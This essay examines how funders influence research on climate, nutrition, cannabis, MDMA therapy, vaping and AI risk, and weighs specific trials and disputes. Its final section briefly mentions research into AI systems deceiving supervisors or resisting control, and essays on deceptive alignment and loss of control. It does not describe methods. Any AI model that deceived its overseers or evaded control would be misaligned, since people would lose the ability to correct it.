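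The people arguing about funding also had funders of their own. The Nathan Cummings Foundation gave Nisbet $100,000 for his report. It had also given millions to the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wanted more support for nuclear power and criticised the strategy Nisbet was assessing. Romm worked for the Center for American Progress, which Nisbet listed among the environmentalists' allies, and the Center's sister organisation supplied some of Romm's numbers. Readers can use these ties to decide which figures to check first, but the errors on each side were visible in the published data.

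More recent sums are larger and no easier to compare. Gunther (2018), in *The failure of climate philanthropy*, estimated that between $600 million and $1.2 billion a year was being spent to fight climate change, much of it outside the United States. In the same year, 29 foundations pledged $4 billion over five years, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Sciences, Publics, Politics*. The ClimateWorks Foundation has since estimated that foundations and individuals worldwide gave between $9.3 billion and $15.8 billion in 2023 to limit climate change. *Actions speak louder than words* (2024) puts the fossil fuel industry's spending on lobbying American politicians at more than $120 million a year. Philanthropy now appears to have much more money, but it also funds forests, farming and clean energy projects across the world, while the lobbying is aimed at a few hundred legislators.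 There is still no reliable total for what think tanks spend on climate doubt.

### A sceptic checks the thermometers

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that the temperature record was good enough to prove the world was warming. He thought earlier researchers might have chosen weather stations badly or adjusted the readings too freely. Many stations were poorly sited, and others stood in cities, which are warmer than the countryside and had grown around the thermometers. In 2010 he started a project called Berkeley Earth to settle the matter. The Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation provided about a quarter of the project's initial budget of roughly $600,000.

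Muller's team used records from more than 36,000 stations, about five times as many as earlier groups had, and developed new statistical methods for combining them. In October 2011 they announced that the land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, which agreed closely with the existing records. Neither urban heat nor poor-quality stations had made much difference to the result. The following July, Muller wrote in the New York Times that global warming was real and that humans were "almost entirely the cause".

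By Goldman's test, this was better evidence than another confirmation from an established climate group. Muller was looking for errors, and if he had found a large one, he would have had every reason to publish it and an eager audience. His team also put its data and computer code online, so neither he nor a donor could easily have distorted the result unnoticed. The result was less independent in another way, because many of the readings came from the same thermometers that earlier researchers had used. His conclusion about the cause of the warming was weaker than his conclusion that warming had occurred. It relied mainly on how well the temperature curve matched the rise in carbon dioxide, and Judith Curry, a climate scientist who had worked on the project's earlier papers, thought the argument too simple. Other researchers had stronger evidence that humans were responsible.

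The result changed few committed opponents' minds. Anthony Watts, who ran a popular sceptical website and had campaigned about badly sited weather stations, had promised to accept whatever the team found. When the findings came out, he objected to the period they covered and to their release before peer review.

### What measurement could and could not settle

Berkeley Earth could check the temperature record because many people had taken measurements for other reasons. Governments run weather stations, ocean buoys and satellites to serve farmers, sailors and pilots, and would do so even without a debate about climate change. Neither side's donors controlled the readings. Environmental foundations paid for very little climate science. In Nisbet's data for 2011 to 2015, general research on the climate and atmosphere received $542,000, about 0.1 per cent of the money.

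A propagandist could still share the readings selectively, because temperatures vary from year to year. Suppose the world warms by 0.2°C per decade, with random variation of typically about 0.1°C in each year. Of two years five years apart, the later one will be cooler about a quarter of the time. The chance falls to about one in 13 for years ten years apart, and about one in 400 for years twenty years apart. People who doubted global warming often used 1998, an exceptionally hot year, as the starting point for claims that it had stopped. Such comparisons can mislead for a while, but each further year of warming makes them harder to repeat, much as larger studies leave the propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model with less to share.

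The choice of which organisations to fund could shape discussion much more on questions that temperature measurements could not settle, such as whether to build reactors or wind farms, or how much a poor country should pay to cut its emissions. The philanthropists' preferences were also most marked on these questions. The measurements did not reach everyone, either. *Foundations of climate change denial* puts agreement among climate scientists that humans are the main cause of warming at over 99 per cent, but cites a recent poll in which only 53 per cent of Americans thought most scientists believed global warming was happening, and a quarter thought scientists disagreed a lot.

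## Nutrition and drug policy: research funded by causes

Donors in the climate dispute paid mainly for campaigning and left most of the measurements to governments. In nutrition and drug policy, donors and public agencies with a cause have paid for the experiments. They earn nothing if a study finds that sugar is harmful or that a drug relieves trauma, but they can bias the literature by choosing which questions and researchers to fund. Researchers can also bias it on their own if they overstate the evidence because they believe in the cause.

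### White hat bias

Mark Cope and David Allison, then at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, named this last tendency "white hat bias", after the heroes of Western films, in a paper published online in 2009 and in print in 2010. They defined it as bias that distorts evidence for the sake of "what may be perceived to be righteous ends" (FoodNavigator, *Study claims obesity research is distorted*, 2009).

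They looked at how other researchers had cited two trials of soft drinks. In the 2004 trial, English primary schools discouraged children from having fizzy drinks. In the 2006 trial, teenagers had sugar-free drinks delivered to their homes. In *Do Scientists Mislead?*, the economist Jayson Lusk quotes their explanation that both trials had a mix of statistically significant and non-significant results on weight, so later authors could choose which to cite. In the school trial, for example, the share of overweight children rose only in the comparison classes, but average body mass index did not differ significantly.

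By their count, 84.3 per cent of papers exaggerated the school trial's evidence that cutting down on the drinks reduced obesity, and 3.5 per cent understated it. For the home-delivery trial, 66.7 per cent exaggerated the evidence and none understated it. FoodNavigator reports that 165 papers cited the school trial and 41 cited the home-delivery trial. The 3.5 per cent was four papers, so the school trial's percentages must cover about 115 of the 165, presumably those that described the results on weight.

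Careless authors should make mistakes in both directions, but these mistakes favoured one side by 24 to one, so carelessness is a poor explanation. However, Cope and Allison themselves decided which descriptions were misleading. Moral conviction is one alternative explanation. Another is that authors often cite a trial to support a point they are already making, and a positive result is more useful for that. Catalog of Bias' *White hat bias* reports a similar imbalance in 437 articles that cited a trial of remdesivir, a drug for Covid-19. Of these, 55.8 per cent mentioned only benefits and 6.4 per cent only harms. This suited both the drug's manufacturer and people hoping for a treatment, so lopsided citation does not reveal the motive behind it. The label "white hat bias" is also easy to apply to an opponent. *The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research* extends it to people with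 strong views on ultra-processed food.

Allison's critics pointed to his own funding. Harris and Patrick (2011), in *Is 'Big Food's' Big Money Influencing the Science of Nutrition?*, list Coca-Cola, Pepsi, the American Beverage Association, Kraft and McDonald's among the organisations that had paid him. An infant formula trade body had funded his research questioning whether breastfeeding protects children from obesity, and breastfeeding was the other subject on which he and Cope found white hat bias. Allison had also resigned as incoming president of the Obesity Society after colleagues objected to a paid statement he wrote for restaurants fighting a New York rule on calorie labels. Scientific American's *Science for Sale* adds that he sat on the editorial board of a leading nutrition journal, where he had a say in what others could publish.

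Cope and Allison declared in their paper that they took money from food and drink companies, among others, and Allison told FoodNavigator that none of his industry contacts had prompted the work. His funding doesn't change the citation counts, which anyone can check by looking up the papers. The funding may help explain why he looked for misleading citations about soft drinks and breastfeeding, where correcting them would help his funders.

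*Are All Conflicts Alike?* examines whether treating personal beliefs like payments makes the payments seem normal. It describes a comparison of articles on sugary drinks and health from 2001 to 2013, when scientists moved from uncertainty to agreement that the drinks were harmful. At least some harm was found by 82 per cent of independent articles, against 7 per cent of those with industry ties. The gap is much wider than the one *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* found across nutrition as a whole, and suggests that industry bias was the larger problem on this question. But the comparison measures both groups against a consensus that rested largely on the independent articles, so it cannot show whether those articles somewhat overstated the harm.

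Better evidence came from *A Trial of Sugar-free or Sugar-Sweetened Beverages and Body Weight in Children* (2012), in which de Ruyter and colleagues gave 641 Dutch children either a sugary drink or a similar sugar-free one every day for 18 months, without telling the children or the staff which was which. Those on the sugary drink gained about a kilogram more. The researchers who had exaggerated the earlier trials were therefore right that sugary drinks increase weight gain, although the evidence at the time was weaker than they had claimed.

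### The sugar industry and the Harvard review

In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body, commissioned nutritionists at Harvard to review the evidence on diet and heart disease. The review, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1967, criticized studies that blamed sugar more harshly than studies that blamed fat. It concluded that people could prevent heart disease by eating less cholesterol and replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat, and that no other dietary change was needed.

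Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz (2016) found the foundation's letters and described them in *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research*. The foundation had paid $6,500 (about $50,000 in 2016 dollars) for the review. Its vice-president, John Hickson, set the review's objective, sent articles for the authors to include and saw drafts. He told them the result was "quite what we had in mind". The published review did not mention the foundation's funding.

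The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer dispute this account in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018). They argue that food companies routinely paid for nutrition research in the 1960s and that journals did not yet expect authors to disclose the funding. The Harvard researchers had also suspected fat, for scientific reasons, before the sugar industry paid for the review. In the historians' view, Kearns and colleagues judged the researchers by later standards and mistook an ordinary scientific disagreement for a plot.

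The two accounts are compatible on most of the facts. The historians are probably right that the money did not change the reviewers' minds, but industrial selection does not require that. Readers of the review still had good reason to want to know that the sugar industry had chosen the topic and read the drafts. The review's effect on policy is harder to establish. In its 1977 dietary goals, a US Senate committee advised Americans to eat less sugar as well as less saturated fat, so the industry had not kept advice against sugar out of official guidance.

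### The Nutrition Science Initiative

People who blamed carbohydrates for obesity later had their own donors. In 2012 the science journalist Gary Taubes and the physician Peter Attia founded the Nutrition Science Initiative, a San Diego charity, to pay for rigorous tests of what makes people fat. Its main backers were Laura and John Arnold, a Texan couple with a fortune from energy trading, who pledged tens of millions of dollars. The Arnolds had nothing to sell, but Taubes had written popular books blaming carbohydrates, so his reputation and some of his income were at stake.

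According to the carbohydrate-insulin hypothesis, a diet high in carbohydrate raises insulin, which traps fat in fat cells and leaves the rest of the body short of fuel. The person then burns less energy and feels hungrier. If this is right, people who replace carbohydrate with fat should burn more energy even if they eat the same number of calories. On the conventional view, the swap should make almost no difference.

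To test this prediction, the charity brought together a team led by Kevin Hall, a physiologist at the US National Institutes of Health who doubted the hypothesis. Seventeen overweight or obese men lived on hospital wards for eight weeks. For the first four they ate a diet with half its energy from carbohydrate, much of it sugar. For the next four they ate a ketogenic diet, with 5 per cent of its energy from carbohydrate and 80 per cent from fat. Both diets had the same calories and protein. For two days each week the men lived in sealed chambers, where the team measured the gases they breathed to calculate how much energy they burned.

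Before the study, the team registered a protocol that named the main outcome and set 150 kilocalories (kcal) a day as the smallest difference that would matter. *Mystery or method?* (Hall, 2019) reports that on the last pair of chamber days, the men burned an average of 2,650 kcal a day on the ketogenic diet and 2,617 on the other, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). With 17 men, these figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −20 to 86 kcal, which excludes the 150 kcal threshold. When the team analysed all the chamber days together, it found a rise of about 100 kcal at the start of the ketogenic diet, which then faded.

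Supporters of the hypothesis quickly pointed out weaknesses in the study, which was published in 2016. It was a small pilot. Every man ate the two diets in the same order, so anything else that changed over the eight weeks could have affected the comparison. The men also lost weight, although the team had meant to keep it steady.

A second measurement produced a different result. The men drank water containing heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen, and researchers used the rate at which these left the body to estimate how much carbon dioxide the men produced over two weeks, including time outside the chambers. By this method, the men at first appeared to burn 151 kcal a day more on the ketogenic diet. The team had classed this measurement as exploratory in advance.

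Hall's team had put its data online, and the charity used them to answer him. *Energy expenditure and body composition changes after an isocaloric ketogenic diet* (Friedman and Appel, 2019), whose first author, Mark Friedman, worked for the Nutrition Science Initiative, analyzed the four days in the chambers separately from the ten days outside them. On the ketogenic diet, the men burned an average of 151 kcal a day more over all 14 days but only 21 kcal a day more in the chambers, which implies a difference of 203 kcal a day on the other ten days ((14 × 151 − 4 × 21) ÷ 10). Including a man whose readings Hall's team had excluded as an outlier raised that difference to 283 kcal. Motion sensors did not record more movement on the ketogenic diet, so exercise could not easily explain the increase.

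Hall replied that Friedman and Appel had made an error in converting carbon dioxide measurements into energy. The conversion depends on the mix of fuels the body burns, which changes when someone loses fat. In the chambers the men ate slightly more than they burned, but outside them they ate less than they burned, so the mix measured inside was wrong for the other days. After Hall corrected for this, the difference outside the chambers was about 185 kcal and no longer significant (p = 0.15). It fell to 59 kcal when he removed two men who had apparently burned far more than they ate without losing weight. Friedman and Appel objected to choosing outliers after seeing the results, and pointed out that other men had inconsistent readings too.

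Hall's correction weakens the evidence for the hypothesis, but the measurements outside the chambers are too imprecise to show whether the hypothesis is true. The interval around his 185 kcal estimate runs from about −75 to 445, and the one around his 59 kcal estimate from about −135 to 255. Both intervals include zero, as well as effects larger than the 150 kcal defined as meaningful in his protocol. The main result from the chambers is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis.

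The charity also helped pay for a much larger trial led by Christopher Gardner at Stanford. *Effect of Low-Fat vs Low-Carbohydrate Diet on 12-Month Weight Loss in Overweight Adults* (2018) reports results for 609 adults randomly assigned to a healthy low-fat or a healthy low-carbohydrate diet. After a year, the low-fat group had lost an average of 5.3 kg and the low-carbohydrate group 6.0 kg. The difference of 0.7 kg was not significant (confidence interval −0.2 to 1.6). The team also tested a popular idea that people with certain genes or a strong insulin response would do better on one of the diets, and found no sign of it.

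Supporters of low-carbohydrate diets had a fair objection to this trial as a test of their hypothesis. Both groups had been told to avoid added sugar and refined grains, so the low-fat group was also avoiding the foods that are most fattening according to the hypothesis. By the end of the year, the low-carbohydrate group still got about 30 per cent of its energy from carbohydrate, far more than the men on Hall's ketogenic diet did. The trial shows that two sensible diets work about equally well for people trying to follow them at home, but it is weaker evidence about what insulin does.

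A third trial supported the hypothesis. *Effects of a low carbohydrate diet on energy expenditure*, which the charity also helped to fund, followed 164 adults who had already lost about 12 per cent of their weight. Those on the low-carbohydrate diet burned about 209 kcal a day more than those on the high-carbohydrate diet. David Ludwig, who helped lead the trial, was among the best-known advocates of the hypothesis. Hall objected that the team had changed its analysis plan. It had first intended to compare energy use with the level before participants lost weight, but later used the level after the weight loss instead. According to Hall, the original comparison showed no significant difference. Ludwig's team answered that it had made the change before anyone knew which participants were on which diet, and that the later baseline was the right one for studying how people keep weight off.

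By then the charity was failing. Attia had left, the Arnolds' foundation had stopped funding it, and the large study meant to follow Hall's pilot never took place. Wired's *The Struggles of a $40 Million Nutrition Science Crusade* (2018) reported that it was down to two part-time employees and Taubes, who was unpaid. The charity has since closed.

### Why the donors could lose

The Arnolds funded two substantial studies whose results contradicted the hypothesis of the charity's founders. This happened partly because the founders believed the hypothesis and wanted to persuade scientists who did not. A study by known supporters would not have persuaded those scientists, so the founders recruited sceptics and accepted the risk of an unfavourable result. A company that privately knows its product is harmful has no reason to take that risk.

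The registered protocol made the result hard to reinterpret. Hall's team had measured energy use in several ways, and a sponsor free to choose among them afterwards could have announced a rise of 151 kcal. Because the protocol had named the chamber measurement as the main outcome, readers could tell that the 151 kcal rise was a secondary finding. The dispute over the third trial shows how much such a plan can matter, since the choice of baseline alone decided whether the result was significant.

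The investigators were also independent of the charity. Hall had a government salary and Gardner a university post, so neither would lose his job by disappointing the Arnolds. The charity could comment on Hall's design and manuscript, but he and his colleagues made the final decisions about what to publish. Finally, instruments and scales measured the outcomes, so a funder's hopes could not change the readings, though researchers could still disagree about how to analyse them, as Hall and Friedman did with readings from a chamber. Berkeley Earth had worked under similar conditions when it confirmed the warming that its founder and one of its donors had doubted.

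These conditions protected the funded studies but did not secure funding for later ones. A donor who dislikes a result can leave it unaltered and still stop funding the subject. The Arnolds may have had other reasons for withdrawing, including the charity's internal quarrels, but their departure ended the programme. If many donors stop after a disappointing result and continue after an encouraging one, encouraging studies will accumulate in the literature even if every study is honest.

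### Cannabis and the institute for drug abuse

A funder's mission can have a similar effect even when nobody dislikes a result. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse is a government agency that studies drug use and addiction. In 2010 a spokeswoman told the New York Times, for *Researchers Find Study of Medical Marijuana Discouraged*, that "our focus is primarily on the negative consequences of marijuana use", and that the institute generally did not fund research on possible medical benefits. Until 2021, the institute's contract farm at the University of Mississippi was also the only legal source of cannabis for American scientists' studies.

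The consultant Jim Hudson compiled a database of grants for cannabis research by public agencies and charities in the United States, Canada and Britain. Science reported the results in *Cannabis research database shows how U.S. funding focuses on harms of the drug* (2020). These funders spent $1.56 billion between 2000 and 2018, about half of it on research into the drug's possible harms. More than $1 billion came from the U.S. National Institute on Drug Abuse. Spending on medical uses grew, but more slowly than the rest.

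A funder's choice of what to study can mislead a casual reader even if no study is biased. Suppose a drug has five harms and five benefits, equally real, and a funder pays for ten sound studies of each harm and one of each benefit. The literature will contain fifty studies that report harm and five that report benefit. A reader can still learn from it how strong the evidence is for a particular harm, but one who counts the studies to decide whether the drug does more harm than good will get the wrong impression.

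The institute had a reasonable defence, since Congress had set it up to deal with drug abuse and other agencies could have paid for research on medical uses. The many people who use cannabis, and their doctors, also need to know its risks. But other funders had not filled the gap in research on medical uses, and drug companies had little reason to run trials of a plant they could not patent. They did pay for trials when they had a product to sell, as when GW Pharmaceuticals tested cannabidiol, a purified cannabis compound, as a treatment for two rare forms of epilepsy. American regulators approved it in 2018.

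### MDMA therapy

Campaigners for a drug can run its trials themselves. Rick Doblin founded the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS) in 1986, shortly after the United States banned MDMA (ecstasy), because he wanted to make the drug a legal medicine. No company would pay for the trials, partly because the patent on MDMA had expired long before, so MAPS raised the money from donors. It created a subsidiary to run the trials, and that subsidiary later became a separate company, Lykos Therapeutics.

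In the two final-stage trials, people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had long sessions of talking therapy after taking either MDMA or a placebo. In the first trial, which Mitchell and colleagues reported in 2021, 67 per cent of those who took MDMA no longer met the definition of PTSD at the end, against 32 per cent of those who took the placebo. In the second, which they reported in 2023, the figures were 71 and 48 per cent.

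The trials had registered protocols, and the US Food and Drug Administration had agreed to their design in advance. The assessors who scored patients' symptoms worked remotely and did not know who had taken MDMA, but the patients usually did because the drug has obvious effects. In the second trial, 94 per cent of those on MDMA and 75 per cent of those on the placebo guessed correctly which they had received. Patients who have waited years for this treatment may feel hopeful if they get it and let down if they don't, and PTSD scores depend on what patients say about their symptoms. Assessors cannot correct for this, whereas a metabolic chamber or a set of scales takes measurements that don't rely on patients' reports.

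Critics also doubted the trials' independence. MAPS had trained the therapists, some of whom were committed to seeing the drug legalised, and former participants alleged that some therapists had encouraged patients to report improvement. The sponsor disputed this. In an earlier trial, two therapists were filmed touching a patient inappropriately during a session. The regulator's staff complained that the trials had not systematically recorded effects such as euphoria, information they needed to judge how likely people were to abuse the drug.

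In June 2024 the regulator's advisers voted nine to two that the evidence did not show that the treatment was effective, and ten to one that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. That August the regulator declined to approve it and asked for another large trial. In the same week, the journal Psychopharmacology retracted three papers on earlier MAPS trials, citing unethical conduct at one site. Lykos dismissed about three-quarters of its staff. In 2025 new investors refinanced the company, which changed its name to Resilient Pharmaceuticals and has been planning the new trial. Australia has let authorised psychiatrists prescribe MDMA for PTSD since 2023.

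The treatment may well work. The gap between the groups was large, and the placebo patients' correct guesses about their treatment might account for only part of it. But donors who believed in the drug had paid for nearly all the important evidence, and people who shared their belief had delivered the therapy. Because patients' hopes could affect every measurement, the regulator had no good way to tell how much of the improvement came from the drug.

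### Vaping, with money on both sides

In the dispute over electronic cigarettes, a company and a philanthropist have paid for opposing work. Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year to the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation favoured moving smokers to less harmful products, some of which Philip Morris sold. It cut ties with the company in 2023 and changed its name. Bloomberg Philanthropies, the charity of the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, announced a $160 million campaign against teenage vaping in 2019. It also funds the University of Bath group whose criticism of tobacco companies' research appears on TobaccoTactics.

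Catalog of Bias takes an example of white hat bias from this dispute. In 2019 Dharma Bhatta and Stanton Glantz, a veteran critic of the tobacco industry and co-author of the study of the Harvard sugar review, reported that vaping raised the risk of heart attacks. Many of the heart attacks in their data had happened years before the person started vaping. Brad Rodu, a researcher whose university post was partly funded by tobacco companies, pointed this out, and the journal retracted the paper in 2020. Glantz stood by the finding. The episode shows why readers should check a criticism even when the critic has industry funding, though it does not establish why the error occurred.

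Randomised trials can show whether vaping helps smokers quit. Lindson, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, reviewed 90 studies for Cochrane. Of the 83 that named their funding, 15 had support from tobacco or vaping companies or an author with such ties. In the trials that compared nicotine vapes with nicotine patches, gum and similar products, people given vapes were 1.59 times as likely to have stopped smoking after at least six months (interval 1.30 to 1.93). Researchers checked this with a biological test instead of relying on participants' reports.

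Lindson and colleagues then left out the industry-funded studies and judged that their conclusions held. In the comparison with patches and gum, the ratio rose to 1.72, so the single industry-funded trial had been less favourable to vaping than the others. In the comparison with nicotine-free vapes, removing the one industry-funded trial lowered the ratio from 1.46 (1.09 to 1.96) to 1.34 (0.98 to 1.82), an interval that just includes no effect. Their judgement is reasonable about the direction of this effect but somewhat overstates its certainty.

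This check is weak evidence about whether industry money biases vaping research, because it removed only one trial from each comparison. The conclusion held mainly because public bodies and charities had paid for most of the evidence. More trials have since strengthened the weaker result. *Can electronic cigarettes (EC) help people stop smoking*, a briefing from Oxford University's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine on the review's November 2025 version, gives a ratio of 1.34 for nicotine against nicotine-free vapes, with a narrower interval of 1.06 to 1.70. That figure still includes industry-funded work. Cochrane's August 2026 update, *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, estimates that of every 100 smokers who try to quit, 8 to 10 succeed with nicotine vapes and 6 with patches or gum.

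Philip Morris and Bloomberg could both accept these figures and still disagree. Bloomberg's campaign is mainly about teenagers, many of whom have never smoked, and it has pushed for bans on the flavours that attract them. Trials in adult smokers do not measure how many teenagers start vaping because of those flavours, or how many smokers would go back to cigarettes if governments banned the flavours. The longest trials in the 2025 review followed people for only two years, so they cannot show what decades of vaping do to the lungs. Both funders have more room to influence discussion of these questions because the evidence comes mostly from surveys and forecasts, in which researchers have many more choices.

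## Who pays for writing on AI risk, and what the money selects

Corporate and philanthropic funders are easy to tell apart in the vaping dispute, but less so in writing on AI risk. Donors with a cause have paid for much of this writing, but several also bought shares in AI companies. The companies publish research on the dangers of their own products, and their founders and employees are becoming large donors.

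### The main donors

Coefficient Giving had given away $7 billion by September 2026 and was on track to give another $2 billion that year, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Most of the $7 billion came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and only a minority of it has gone to AI. Other donors now give through the organisation too, and supplied over $200 million of the $1 billion or more that it directed in 2025, according to Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

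Fortune (2025) names three other large donors: Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who gave heavily before his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and a jury convicted him of fraud. Fortune took these names from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology and culture and a persistent critic of AI risk writing. She estimated in 2025 that they and Moskovitz had together spent more than $1 billion to study or reduce the risk that AI poses to human existence.

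In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a map of the field that put its total funding at $2.879 billion. That figure is far too broad to use as an estimate of what donors have spent on writing. It covers hundreds of groups and includes fellowships, policy work, campaigning, lobbying for a ban, and laboratory research such as testing whether an AI system will deceive its supervisors. The increase since 2025 may come from new grants, a wider search or both.

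### Donors who held shares

Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and attended its board meetings without a vote. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, who for years led the AI work at Open Philanthropy, which they fund, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

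The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and has a non-voting seat on its board. Bankman-Fried's companies put $500 million into Anthropic, and the administrators of FTX's bankruptcy sold the shares in 2024. Such ties existed before Anthropic. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI risk, introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to Peter Thiel, the main donor to Yudkowsky's own institute. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

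A donor with these holdings could gain or lose by exaggerating the danger. A warning that AI may soon be powerful enough to escape its makers' control can make the company building it look valuable. It may also lead to rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. The AI researcher Deborah Raji raised this objection to proposals for licensing advanced AI, according to The New American, a conservative magazine. But if the warning led governments to halt development, the shares would lose much of their value.

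Shareholders' interests are easier to predict on the question of what to do about the danger. They gain if people conclude that careful companies should keep building and lose if people conclude that everyone should stop. Moskovitz argued against that interest when he told the New York Times that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing". But he had already given up his personal gain from the shares, so his statement is weak evidence of how other shareholders would behave.

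### The Anthropic flotation

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $80 billion in the largest IPO ever. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* puts the company's valuation at $1.5 trillion and says that its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. The company has separately promised 5 per cent of its shares, worth $75 billion at that valuation, to a public benefit fund. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, adds that Anthropic offered to match early employees' donations three to one, and that about half of its staff take part in donation matching.

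Perhaps little of the public benefit fund will go to writing on AI risk. Anthropic has suggested spending some of it on the effects of AI on jobs, has ruled out lobbying and political donations, and plans to keep its safety research in-house. Its founders and employees can give their own money as they like, and many of them have links to effective altruism. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns 26 per cent of the company, a stake Olson values at about $130 billion.

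Berger told Smith that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He based this on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion annually. The estimate depends on both listings succeeding, and it covers giving to every cause. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much of the money would come to Coefficient Giving. Even 2 per cent of $40 billion would be $800 million a year, enough to match Weiss-Blatt's total in under four years.

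Budgets for checking AI companies would then rise and fall with the companies' share prices. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, calls independent scrutiny of the most advanced AI "a derivative" of the companies' valuations. Even a charity whose donors never interfered would have reason to worry about a finding that could halve its income. Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their stake to a nonprofit, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the nonprofit still does better if Anthropic does. Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient Giving is becoming "the Anthropic Foundation" and says it has less at stake in the companies' rivalries than the companies do.

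### Research by the companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish research on how their systems could deceive people or resist control. Outsiders can't do some of this work because they lack full access to the companies' strongest systems. The companies also decide which results outsiders see. If a company publishes three worrying experiments, a reader can't tell whether it ran three or thirty, or whether it withheld the worst results. Facebook's research on its own products is hard to interpret for the same reason.

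The companies do publish findings that count against their products. They may do it out of concern, or because it helps them recruit researchers and gives them a say in how governments regulate AI. Whatever the motive, company papers are not a neutral check on donor-funded ones. The people who write the two kinds of paper often trained in the same programmes and use the same concepts, and some have worked for both companies and donor-funded groups.

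### Choosing the questions

The simplest way for a funder to influence a field is to choose what gets studied. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a round of grants from a coalition of other foundations, for work such as holding technology companies accountable for their economic effects and giving communities a say in how AI is used. The whole round came to about half of Redwood's grant. The coalition has promised $500 million over five years, so the gap will probably narrow. But for most of the past decade, people who wanted to write about catastrophe had a richer funder than people who wanted to write about present harms.

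Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) identified four routes by which ideas about AI safety spread: online communities (including careers advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to a summary by CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, they argue that people can evaluate the field's claims only if they understand the culture that connects those claims to the field's moral convictions. Their qualitative study documents how the community recruits and persuades people, but does not establish how many of the community's conclusions would have been different with other funders.

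An essay contest that Open Philanthropy held in 2023 is a useful test of how much a funder controls the answers. Open Philanthropy asked how likely human-level AI was to arrive by 2043, and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe through loss of control if it arrived by 2070. The judges divided $225,000 among six essays, most of which argued that the danger was smaller or further away than people in the field tended to think. One was titled *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, and another concluded that a common way of training AI was probably safe.

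A funder that only wanted alarm would not have paid for those essays. But the contest still directed six winners and many other entrants to write about loss of control rather than, say, surveillance or monopoly. Even an essay that puts the danger at 1 per cent adds to the literature that treats loss of control as the risk to estimate. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse influenced cannabis research in much the same way.

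The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the field for publishing much of its influential work as reports and forum posts that never go through ordinary peer review, and its writers for citing one another's reports as authorities. A donor can make this easier by paying for staff who do not need journal articles to keep their jobs. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths by doing so.

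There were reasons to publish work on AI risk outside journals. Berger recalls that when his colleagues first took up the subject, people thought it "really weird", and a young academic who wrote about it in 2010 would have had trouble getting published or promoted. Journals are also slow for a technology that changes every few months. Thorstad's career complicates any simple link between funding and conclusions, because he wrote a paper against the idea of runaway self-improvement in AI while working at an Oxford institute that Open Philanthropy helped to fund.

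### Choosing the people

Luke Muehlhauser, who runs the organisation's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, said in 2024 that most of its money for AI risk had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, because it was very unsure how large the risks were and what would reduce them. He said its AI teams spent almost no time advocating particular policies themselves, but paid many people to develop and debate policies, and those people often disagreed.

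In October 2023 Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Many had come through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics cited in the article feared that the fellows would lead policymakers to prioritise AI catastrophe over other concerns, to the benefit of the leading AI companies.

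Open Philanthropy replied that it had no part in screening, training or placing the fellows, and that Horizon was a separate organisation. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology or pursue particular policies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because fellows could help write rules on a subject in which their funder had an interest.

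Both sides could be right, because a programme that doesn't ask applicants for their opinions can still end up with people who share one, if they hear about it from like-minded friends and apply because they already care about the subject. Fellowships and career grants shape a field more directly than the company's money did in Holman and Bruner's simulation, because they determine which newcomers can afford to enter. Princeton CITP notes that members of the AI safety community have since spread through industry, universities and policy bodies, which gives them a lasting part in the debate. The reports document the fellows' placements but not their effect, and nobody has published a comparison of the fellows' policy advice with that of other congressional staff.

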